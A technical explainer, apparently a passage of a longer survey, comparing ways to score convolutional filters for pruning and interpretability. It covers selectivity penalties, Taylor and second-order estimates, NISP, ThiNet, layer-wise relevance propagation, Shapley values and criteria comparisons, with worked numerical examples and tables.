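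Removing units in groups can also change conclusions about selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues agreed with Morcos's result when they removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many.

The pattern also appears in audio. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that 26 units in an audio network responded specifically to classical music and jazz. Silencing them affected genre classification more than silencing randomly chosen units did.

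### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a filter from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective filters in the first place. The remaining filters developed alongside the one that is now missing. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · mean selectivity

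A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They averaged the index within each convolutional layer and then across layers, and trained 20 networks for each setting.

| Network and images | Change in mean selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
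| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α they tried. At α = 5, the ResNet-18 reached only about 25%.

The filters could still have carried class information despite their low selectivity. A filter that responds equally to about 64% of the classes and does not activate for the rest has a selectivity index of 0.22, which was the mean in the best ResNet-18. Adding a constant to a network's activations could also lower the index without removing class information.

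Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely rearranged the networks' activations. The penalised networks differed from the ordinary ones by more than a constant shift or a remixing of filters could explain. The highest selectivity that any weighted combination of filters could reach also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty reduced selectivity, but combinations of filters close to the classifier could still separate the classes well.

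### Selective filters early in training

It is unclear why networks learn selectivity if they need so little of it. To investigate, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four successive stages of the network during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in every stage except the last, where it stayed high.

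They then removed filters, most selective first, and compared the damage at different points in training. Removing selective filters from the network's early and middle stages did more damage early in training than later, most clearly in the third stage. But in those stages, removing random filters did even more damage throughout training. Removing selective filters did more damage than random removal only in the last stage.

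Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the first three stages with α = −20. Penalising it from the start of training clearly lowered final accuracy. Networks did almost as well as unpenalised ones when the penalty began after one epoch or later. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did not help.

The first epoch therefore seems important, but its effects are not permanent. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over the next 20 or more epochs. The penalty was also very strong. At a mean selectivity of 0.3, it would add 6 to the loss, nearly as much as the classification loss of 6.9 from guessing among 1,000 classes. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help show whether the harm came from losing selectivity or from disrupting the start of training.

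### How the results fit together

Suppose a network recognises 100 equally common classes. Removing a specialised filter lowers accuracy by 24 points on one class and leaves the others unchanged, so overall accuracy falls by 0.24 points. Removing a general filter lowers accuracy by one point on every class, so overall accuracy falls by a full point. The general filter is about four times as important for overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues' results would suggest. For the one class, the specialised filter is 24 times as important, the kind of effect Zhou and colleagues measured.

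Suppose an engineer retrains the network with a penalty on selectivity. The new network might recognise the same class from a combination of ten general filters and lose no accuracy. The first network would still need its specialised filter, because it never learned that combination. Leavitt and Morcos's result therefore concerns what a network must learn, and it does not predict the effect of removing a filter from a trained one. The early-training result indicates that selective filters may help a network start learning, even if it could later work with fewer.

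### Pruning for some classes or against one

An engineer who needs only some of a network's classes can score its filters on those classes alone when choosing which to prune. Mittal and colleagues tested this on 52 ImageNet classes. Pruning by their gradient score worked slightly better this way, but still did not beat pruning at random. With 75% of the filters pruned, accuracy after fine-tuning was 65.5% with gradients from the 52 classes, 63.4% with gradients from all images and 69.2% with random choice. With 25% pruned, these figures were 85.7%, 84.9% and 85.9%.

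Pruning can also make a network forget a class. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) averages each filter's maximum activation over the images of the unwanted class and subtracts the corresponding average over all other images. It then prunes the filters with the largest differences. Unlike the selectivity index, this difference is not divided by the sum of the two averages, so filters with a large output scale tend to score higher.

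When all classes matter, the engineer has to combine each unit's class scores into one. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) found that ranking units by their highest score for any class lowered overall accuracy, because a high score for one class was enough to rank a unit highly. Its compromise is to sort a unit's class scores and average 11 evenly spaced values, from the lowest to the highest. A unit with a score of 1 for one class and 0 for 99 others gets 0.01 from the mean, 1 from the maximum and 0.09 from the compromise. In the experiments, the compromise reduced the differences in accuracy between classes while keeping overall accuracy high.

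### Finding the filters for one class

Someone who cares about a single class can combine class averages with removal tests:

1. Compute every filter's average for the target class and for each other class, using the same number of images per class.
2. Make a list of candidates with a high average for the target class, including filters that also respond to other classes.
3. Remove each candidate in turn and measure the change in accuracy on every class, not only on the target.
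4. Remove the most damaging candidates together, and compare the result with removing equally many random filters from the same layer.
5. Repeat the measurements on separate images.

The second step should not select filters by the selectivity index alone, because the purpose also matters. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tried to change a network's answers by amplifying the filters associated with a class. One filter had a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats, so it appeared in the list for cats, but amplifying it favoured "dog". Using only filters whose highest selectivity was for the target class raised the success rate from 58.9% to 76.3%.

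For removal tests, the same rule could discard essential filters. If the wheel filter averaged 4.0 on bicycles and 3.9 on unicycles, the rule would omit it from the unicycle list, even though the network might depend on it to recognise unicycles.

Measuring every class in the third step also reveals false improvements. If a removal makes the network predict "bicycle" more often, accuracy on bicycles may rise from 80% to 84% while accuracy on motorcycles falls from 85% to 70% because the network misclassifies more of them as bicycles. *NuWa* (2025) found real gains in vision transformers, where removing certain weights improved performance on chosen classes. Existing importance scores failed to identify these weights even when computed on images of those classes, so the method learns which weights to switch off during further training.

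The fifth step is needed because the largest of many class drops can be large by chance. Suppose a removal changes 4% of the answers at random, half of them from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. With 365 classes of 200 images each, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests on Places, the worst class will typically lose about 4 points of accuracy. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, as on ImageNet, it will lose about 9. A drop of 50 points is far larger than either, but a drop of 8 on ImageNet may not recur on new images.

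An engineer who prunes the network in several rounds should repeat the class measurements after each one. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* describes how, once a class becomes less accurate, the filters that support it receive lower scores, so the next round is more likely to delete them and lower the accuracy further. The paper proposes monitoring the harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which falls sharply when any class does badly. For two classes at 100% and 20%, the ordinary mean is 60% but the harmonic mean is 33%.

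## Adding gradients and downstream weights to the score

The simplest way to account for later layers is to multiply a filter's average activation by the size of the weights v that the next layer applies to its map:

B_k = A_k · Σ |v|

If the filter's output grows tenfold and the outgoing weights shrink tenfold, B_k stays the same. The calculation needs no labels and no further passes through the network. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* mentions a pruning method that scores single weights similarly, by multiplying each weight's size by the activation it receives.

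But B_k covers only one layer, so a strong connection to a useless filter counts as much as one to an important filter. The gradient of the loss accounts for all later layers.

### The first-order Taylor score

Suppose an activation has the value a, and let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to it. If the loss followed a straight line all the way from a to zero, it would end at

L(0) ≈ L(a) − g · a

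This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Removing a filter sets its whole feature map to zero, so the estimated change in loss is the sum over all positions:

ΔL_k ≈ −Σ g_k(x, y) · f_k(x, y)

One backward pass per image gives all the gradients, so scoring every filter in the bird classifier takes about 6,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes, a tiny fraction of what the oracle needs.

The network that tells cats from dogs shows how good the estimate can be. With a final GAP layer and a photograph of a cat, it simplifies to

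ΔL_k ≈ P(dog) · (w_k^cat − w_k^dog) · F_k

| Filter | Pooled activation | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.52 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.24 | −0.20 |

Filter A has the highest activation, and its estimated effect is correctly zero. The estimates for B and C have the right sign and roughly the right size.

In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues turned the estimate into a score by averaging over positions, taking the absolute value for each image, and averaging over N images:

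T_k = (1 / N) · Σ |(1 / HW) · Σ g_k(x, y) · f_k(x, y)|

If the gradient had the same value g at every position, for every filter and image, T_k would equal |g| · A_k, and the filters would rank in the same order as by average activation. Ranking filters by average activation therefore in effect assumes equal gradients. When gradients differ, the order can reverse. A filter with an average of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 at every position scores 0.04, while one with an average of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.2 at every position scores 0.1.

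The Taylor score also solves the problem of arbitrary scale. If a filter's output grows tenfold and the next layer's weights on it shrink tenfold, each gradient falls to a tenth, so the product of activation and gradient stays the same. The problem of constant output remains, because the score estimates the effect of setting the filter's output to zero. Multiplying the gradient by A_k − f_k(x, y) instead estimates the effect of replacing the output with its mean.

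### Why the sign has to go

In a fully trained network, averaging the signed estimates over all training images would give a score close to zero for every filter, however important the filter is, even though the oracle also measures the change in average loss. At a minimum of the training loss, multiplying all of a filter's weights and its bias by 1.01 leaves the loss unchanged to first order. In a network without batch normalization, this has exactly the same effect as multiplying the filter's feature map by 1.01, so the signed estimates must cancel over the training images. With batch normalization, the same argument applies to γ and β instead of the weights and bias.

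The useful information is how much the estimates vary. Molchanov and colleagues point out that if the signed estimates are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, their mean absolute value is σ · √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. A filter therefore gets a high score if removing it would help on some images and hurt on others, and a low score if removing it would hardly affect any image.

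In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues changed the order of these operations. They multiplied each channel by an imaginary gate with the value 1 and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate, which equals Σ g_k · f_k. They averaged this gradient over a small batch of images, squared it, and then averaged the squares over many batches. For the usual classification loss, the mean squared gradient approximates the curvature of the loss if the network's predicted probabilities are realistic. A score built from first derivatives can therefore rank filters much as a second-order estimate would.

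Unlike the 2016 score, the gate's gradient is not divided by the number of positions. In VGG-16, first-layer maps have 256 times as many positions as last-layer maps, so the division distorts comparisons between layers. This may be one reason the raw 2016 score agreed so poorly with the oracle across layers. Without normalisation, the gate score reached a rank correlation of 0.97 across all tested layers of ResNet-101.

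When Molchanov and colleagues moved the gate from after batch normalization to before it, the score's correlation with the oracle fell from 0.96 to 0.28 for the first convolutions in a ResNet-18's blocks. Batch normalization cancels a small rescaling of its input, so a gate placed before it has almost no gradient, even if closing the gate completely would badly damage the network.

No single way of combining images was best on every network. Squaring the gradient for each image separately, instead of for each batch, lowered the correlation within layers from 0.87 to 0.82 on ResNet-101 and from 0.97 to 0.80 on VGG11, but raised it from 0.85 to 0.90 on DenseNet-201.

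### Where the straight line fails

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a whole filter. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 6 points, all of which come from one filter. The network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, so the loss is only 0.002 and barely changes when the filter's output changes slightly. The Taylor estimate for removing the filter is a rise of 0.015. Actually removing it eliminates the lead and raises the loss by 0.69, nearly 50 times the estimate. This problem, called saturation, is worst on the images that a network classifies most confidently.

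A ReLU can hide a channel's effect from the gradient. Suppose a filter in the next layer has the value −1 before its ReLU, and one incoming channel contributes −3 to this value. The output is zero and stays at zero when the channel changes slightly, so the gradient along this path is zero. But removing the channel raises the value to 2, which passes through the ReLU. The error comes from switching the ReLU on, and derivatives at the starting point contain no information about that. A small second-order term therefore doesn't rule out this error, though Molchanov and colleagues justify ignoring higher-order terms partly by arguing that the ReLU keeps the second-order term small.

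First-order methods also estimate the effect of removing several filters at once by adding up the individual estimates. In the earlier example of two redundant filters, each contributes 1.0 to the correct class's lead of 1.2. The estimated increase in loss is 0.23 for removing either filter and 0.46 for removing both, but the actual increases are 0.33 and 0.91. Recomputing the scores during pruning reduces this estimation error. When Molchanov and colleagues deleted 10,000 filters from a ResNet-101 in a single step, its final error on ImageNet was 25.3%, compared with 24.6% when they deleted the filters in small groups and updated the scores in between.

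Positive and negative products can cancel within a map. If activation times gradient is 2 at one position and −2 at another, the sum is zero. Zero is the right answer for a small change to the whole map, but it may be wrong for complete removal, because the linear approximation can be off by different amounts at the two positions. Taking absolute values before adding gives 4, but that counts effects that may actually cancel.

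### Second-order terms

A second-order expansion also includes the curvature h:

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −g · a + ½ · h · a²

In the cat and dog example, the extra term changes the estimates for B and C to +0.52 and −0.20, which match the actual changes to two decimal places. In the saturated example, it raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, still far below 0.69.

For a whole feature map, the exact second-order term includes every pair of positions. A 14 × 14 map has 19,110 pairs, so practical methods usually ignore the pairs and keep one curvature per position. Optimal Brain Damage does this and also drops the first-order term, because the average gradient is zero at a minimum. In Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 implementation, computing Optimal Brain Damage scores took 30 times as long as computing Taylor scores, although they note that a better implementation might take only 50% longer.

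The second-order score was modestly more accurate. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Molchanov and colleagues found that its correlation with the oracle across layers was 0.957, compared with 0.924 for the first-order score. They used only the first-order score on their ImageNet networks because computing second derivatives required too much memory. Pruning ResNet-101 with this score removed 40% of its operations and 30% of its weights, and after fine-tuning the error was 22.65%, compared with 22.63% for the original.

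### Passing scores back and reconstructing the next layer

Neuron Importance Score Propagation, or NISP, starts from importance scores for the features that enter the final classifier and passes them back layer by layer. A unit's score is the sum of the next layer's scores, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight:

s_i = Σ |w_ij| · s_j

A unit with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 to two units that score 1 and 3 gets a score of 0.5 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = 1.1. Each downstream score is multiplied by the absolute value of the weight because a change of size d in unit i can change unit j by at most |w_ij| · d, where w_ij is the weight from i to j. This bound holds because a ReLU never enlarges a change.

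Unlike average activation, NISP includes the outgoing weights but leaves out the activations, so a dead filter with large outgoing weights gets a high score. Multiplying a filter's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also cuts its score to a tenth, although the network's output stays the same. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, add that NISP selects filters layer by layer without comparing importance across the network.

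ThiNet, another pruning method from 2017, asks how well the next layer's output survives without certain channels. For a sample of positions and images, let z_k be channel k's contribution to one value in the next layer's output. The method looks for a set D of channels to delete that minimises

Σ (Σ z_k)²

where the inner sum runs over the channels in D and the outer sum over the sample. The contributions combine activations and weights, so scale has no effect, and the calculation needs no labels. Because it adds the contributions before squaring, it also recognises channels that cancel each other.

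Trying every set is impossible, so ThiNet adds channels to D one at a time. Suppose three channels contribute 1, −1 and 0.5 at every sampled position. Deleting the first two together would change nothing because they cancel. But the greedy search starts with the third, which has the smallest contribution, then adds the second, so it misses that pair. A more basic limitation is that ThiNet is designed to preserve everything in the next layer's output, whether or not the classifier uses it.

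Molchanov and colleagues report lower errors than NISP and ThiNet on ResNet-50. At about 2.3 billion operations per image, their network had an error of 25.5%, compared with 27.9% for NISP. With heavier pruning, their network had an error of 28.3%, compared with 31.6% for ThiNet, and used slightly fewer operations. But much of the gap with ThiNet came from the choice of layers to prune. When they left the channels on the shortcuts unpruned, as many methods do, their error rose to 30.7%.

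### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, comes from research on explaining predictions. It assigns a total relevance of 1 to the correct class and distributes it backwards through the network. The rule that Yeom and colleagues use for pruning divides each unit's relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j [(a_i · w_ij)⁺ / Σ_m (a_m · w_mj)⁺] · R_j

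The plus sign means that negative products count as zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.6 receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three channels, and a unit with relevance 0.4 receives 0, 1 and 1. The first unit passes 0.45, 0.15 and 0 back to them, and the second passes back 0, 0.2 and 0.2. The channels end up with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, which again add up to 1. A filter's score is the sum of the relevance over its map, averaged over images.

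LRP in effect normalises scores across layers by giving every layer the same total, although Yeom and colleagues argue that equal totals make normalisation unnecessary. The average filter scores 1/64 of that total in a layer of 64 filters and 1/512 in a layer of 512, so pruning the lowest scores tends to remove more filters from wide layers. In their VGG-16, LRP did mostly prune the later, wider layers at first.

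When LRP starts from one class, it also ignores what a filter contributes to the other classes. In the cat and dog example, the contributions to "cat" are 0.4, 1.5 and −0.4, so LRP gives filter A 21% of the relevance, although removing A changes neither probability.

LRP's main advantage appears when data is scarce. Yeom and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, kept only the outputs for three randomly chosen classes, and pruned them with ten images per class and no fine-tuning. They repeated this for 20 random choices of classes. For each of the other methods, the table gives LRP's largest accuracy lead, in percentage points, at any level of pruning.

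| Network | Lead over Taylor score | Lead over weight size |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.6 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.8 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.8 | 30.2 |

These are the largest gaps, and typical ones are smaller. The task also favours any score that can identify filters left over from the other 997 classes. Average activation might do that well too, but the experiment did not include it.

Experiments on small artificial datasets suggest why LRP needs so few images. With ten images per class, about 93% of the 250 units that LRP ranked as most important were the same in two different samples, compared with only about half for the Taylor score. Over all 3,000 units, however, the rank correlation between samples was only about 0.15 for LRP and 0.08 for the Taylor score. With a single image per class, ranking by weight size, which needs no images, preserved the networks best.

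With fine-tuning after each round of pruning, the results depended strongly on the network. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network, task and share of filters pruned | Unpruned | Weight size | Taylor score | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| VGG-16, flowers, 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 30% | 93.6 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
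| ResNet-50, flowers, 70% | 77.8 | 51.9 | 58.6 | 76.8 |

On ResNet-50 with the flowers dataset, the network pruned by LRP kept about a third more operations than the one pruned by the Taylor score, which may explain some of LRP's lead over the Taylor score. Operation count can't explain LRP's lead over pruning by weight size, because that network kept even more operations.

LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per image, like the Taylor score, but requires more preparation. Yeom and colleagues had to merge each batch normalization step of the ResNets into the preceding convolution, because LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The result may also depend on the choice of propagation rule.

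### Shapley values

Removing one filter from an otherwise intact network misses redundancy. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, average a filter's effect over many partly pruned networks. Let v(S) be the accuracy when only the filters in the set S are active, and n the number of filters. The value of filter k is

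φ_k = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with k) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain k. The factor in front makes φ_k the average effect of adding filter k when all the filters join in random order.

Suppose a network has 90% accuracy with two identical filters, 90% with either one alone, and 50% with neither. Removing just one filter has no effect, so each has an oracle score of zero. In half of the orders in which the filters can be added, a given filter comes before its duplicate and adds 40 points, and in the other half it adds nothing. Each filter therefore has a Shapley value of 20 points, and the two values sum to the pair's total contribution of 40.

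This divides credit fairly but is a poor guide to pruning. Both filters have the same high value, even though an engineer could delete either one without hurting the network's performance. The calculation also includes many networks with most of their filters missing, which behave differently from a lightly pruned one.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A layer of 512 filters has 2⁵¹² possible sets, so one has to sample random orders of the filters. A hundred orders require about 51,200 evaluations of the network on the whole set of images, a hundred times as many as removing each filter once. Shapley values are therefore most practical for a single layer or a short list of filters.

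### 396 scores under one procedure

Papers that propose a new score usually propose a new pruning procedure along with it, which makes scores hard to compare. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, kept the procedure fixed and varied only the score. They split each score into four choices:

1. the input, either the filter's weights or its output
2. the quantity computed for each value, such as the value itself or its product with the gradient
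3. the reduction, which turns all these quantities into one number, for instance by adding their squares
4. the scaling, for instance dividing by the number of values or by the norm of the layer's scores

Combining the options gave 396 scores, most of them new. Persand and colleagues tested them on five networks for CIFAR-10, always deleting the lowest-scoring filter in the whole network and retraining when training accuracy fell too far. For each type of score, the table gives the highest percentage of convolutional weights they could remove without lowering accuracy by more than one point.

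| Network | Outputs only | Weights only | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 88.1 |
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 38.0 | 34.6 | 39.5 |
| NIN | 28.0 | 37.6 | 51.7 |
| AlexNet | 79.5 | 85.9 | 90.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 91.5 | 90.9 | 94.6 |

Average activation belongs in the "Outputs only" column. Even the best score of that type did worse than the best weight-based score on three of the five networks. Gradients helped on all five, although the comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because most of the 396 scores used gradients and a larger group is more likely to include a score that does well by chance.

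Reduction and scaling mattered as much as the underlying quantity. Persand and colleagues scored filters in the small CIFAR-10 network by the sum of their squared weights. They removed 34.6% of the network's weights when they divided this sum by the number of weights, but only 20.2% when they used ℓ2 normalisation within the layer. On NIN, ℓ2 normalisation worked best for the same score.

They advise against only one reduction, the plain signed sum. They blame cancellation between positive and negative values, but their own results suggest a different cause. Squaring the sum allows the same cancellation, yet a score of this kind was the best of all on two networks. The plain sum more likely fails because it ranks large negative values lowest, so the procedure first deletes filters whose removal changes the loss a great deal. This fits the earlier finding that the absolute change in loss is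 a better guide to pruning than the signed change.

Persand and colleagues also found that keeping the first-order term often improved second-order scores, because the gradients in their trained networks were rarely zero. Retraining still mattered more than any of these refinements. Pruning with the best score removed 51.7% of NIN's weights with retraining and 27.1% without it. For SqueezeNet, the figures were 94.6% and 69.3%.

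### When criteria disagree

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared the filter rankings that different criteria produce. Criteria based on the size of a filter's weights, or on its distance from the other filters in the layer, gave almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.9 in most layers. Agreement between criteria of different types, including weight size, Taylor scores, γ, entropy and the share of zeros, varied from layer to layer. The correlation between γ and weight size was above 0.9 in some layers, but in others most pairs of criteria stayed below 0.7, and a filter could rank as important under one criterion and redundant under another.

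Two criteria can rank units differently and still preserve accuracy about equally well, because a network with many spare units can lose quite different sets of them without harm. In the artificial tasks that Yeom and colleagues studied, LRP and weight size preserved training accuracy about equally well with enough images, although at most 10% of their first 250 deletions were the same, which is about the overlap expected by chance.

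Huang and colleagues also point out that many scores barely distinguish between filters. If four filters score 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, deleting the lowest is close to a random choice. They measure the spread by dividing the variance of a layer's scores by their mean. By this measure, Taylor scores and γ were nearly uniform in the deeper layers of a VGG-16, while entropy and the share of zeros varied widely. But the measure depends on scale, since multiplying all scores by ten makes it ten times as large, and a wide spread doesn't mean the ranking is correct.

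They also deleted randomly chosen filters with similar scores from VGG networks for CIFAR-100, fine-tuned the networks, and repeated this 20 times. When they scored filters by weight size and deleted 10% of each layer in a VGG-16, final accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 72.7%. They conclude that filters with nearly equal scores may not be equally important. Some of that range must come from fine-tuning, which gives slightly different results each time even when the same filters are deleted.

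### Are large weights the important ones?

Of the alternatives to average activation, weight size takes the least computation because it requires no images. It beat average activation in several pruning comparisons, but did no better than random choice when Molchanov and colleagues pruned a small LeNet for CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning.

*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tested the underlying assumption that larger weights matter more in 2026, on networks for CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The paper ranks single weights rather than whole filters. Of the 10% of weights whose removal affected accuracy most, at most about a quarter were also among the largest 10%, compared with a tenth expected by chance. The low overlap is partly expected, because removing one weight out of many changes few or no answers, so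 accuracy can't distinguish most weights from each other.

Changing many weights together gave clearer results. Some ways of altering the largest 10% lowered accuracy by 45% to 80%, while altering the same number of random weights lowered it by 3% to 7%. Deleting the largest 10% and retraining the rest left accuracy 10% to 20% below the original. Nearly all of this lasting loss came from deleting a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%.

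So a few very large weights seem indispensable, but most large weights are replaceable. It is uncertain whether the same is true of filters, because a filter combines hundreds or thousands of weights and its norm may not reveal a single extreme weight.

### Using more than one score

A score that takes little compute can also select candidates for closer examination. *FedASAP* (Bagri, Garg and Sundaresan, 2026) does this for networks that outline tumours and other lesions in brain scans. Several hospitals train the networks together without sharing their images, and each hospital prunes its own copy. The Taylor score first marks a fixed percentage of filters as candidates. A small classifier then selects which of these to delete, using seven statistics of each filter's average feature map, including its mean, entropy and skewness.

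The pruned networks had 45% and 73% fewer weights on two collections of scans, and Bagri and colleagues report that these networks outlined lesions more accurately than competing methods. However, the classifier's training labels come from the Taylor score. The candidates are its examples of filters to delete, and a sample of the other filters provides its examples of filters to keep. The classifier can therefore learn which activation patterns usually go with a low Taylor score, but not which filters the network can do without. Training it on the measured effect of removing each of a few hundred filters would address this.

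The same two-stage approach works without a classifier if the actual effect of removal is measured only for the candidates. The table shows how this applies to the main uses of an importance score.

| Purpose | Score | Data and passes | Check still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one prediction | Last layer before GAP: difference between a filter's contributions to two classes. Earlier layers: activation times the gradient of the difference between the two class scores | One image, one forward pass; one backward pass for earlier layers | Set the top filters to zero on that image and compare the change in the score difference with the estimate |
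| Remove filters without fine-tuning | Taylor score measured after batch normalization; LRP if there are only a few images per class | Labelled images like those in later use, one forward and one backward pass each | Measure the removal effect of the candidates on separate images, first singly and then together |
| Prune and fine-tune | Weight size, or a Taylor score recomputed after each round | No images for weight size; one forward and one backward pass per training image for the Taylor score | Compare with several random selections that have the same number of filters per layer and the same fine-tuning |
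| Protect one class | Taylor score computed only on images of that class | Labelled images of the class for the score and of all classes for the check, one forward and one backward pass per scored image | Remove the low-scoring filters together and measure accuracy on every class, using separate images |
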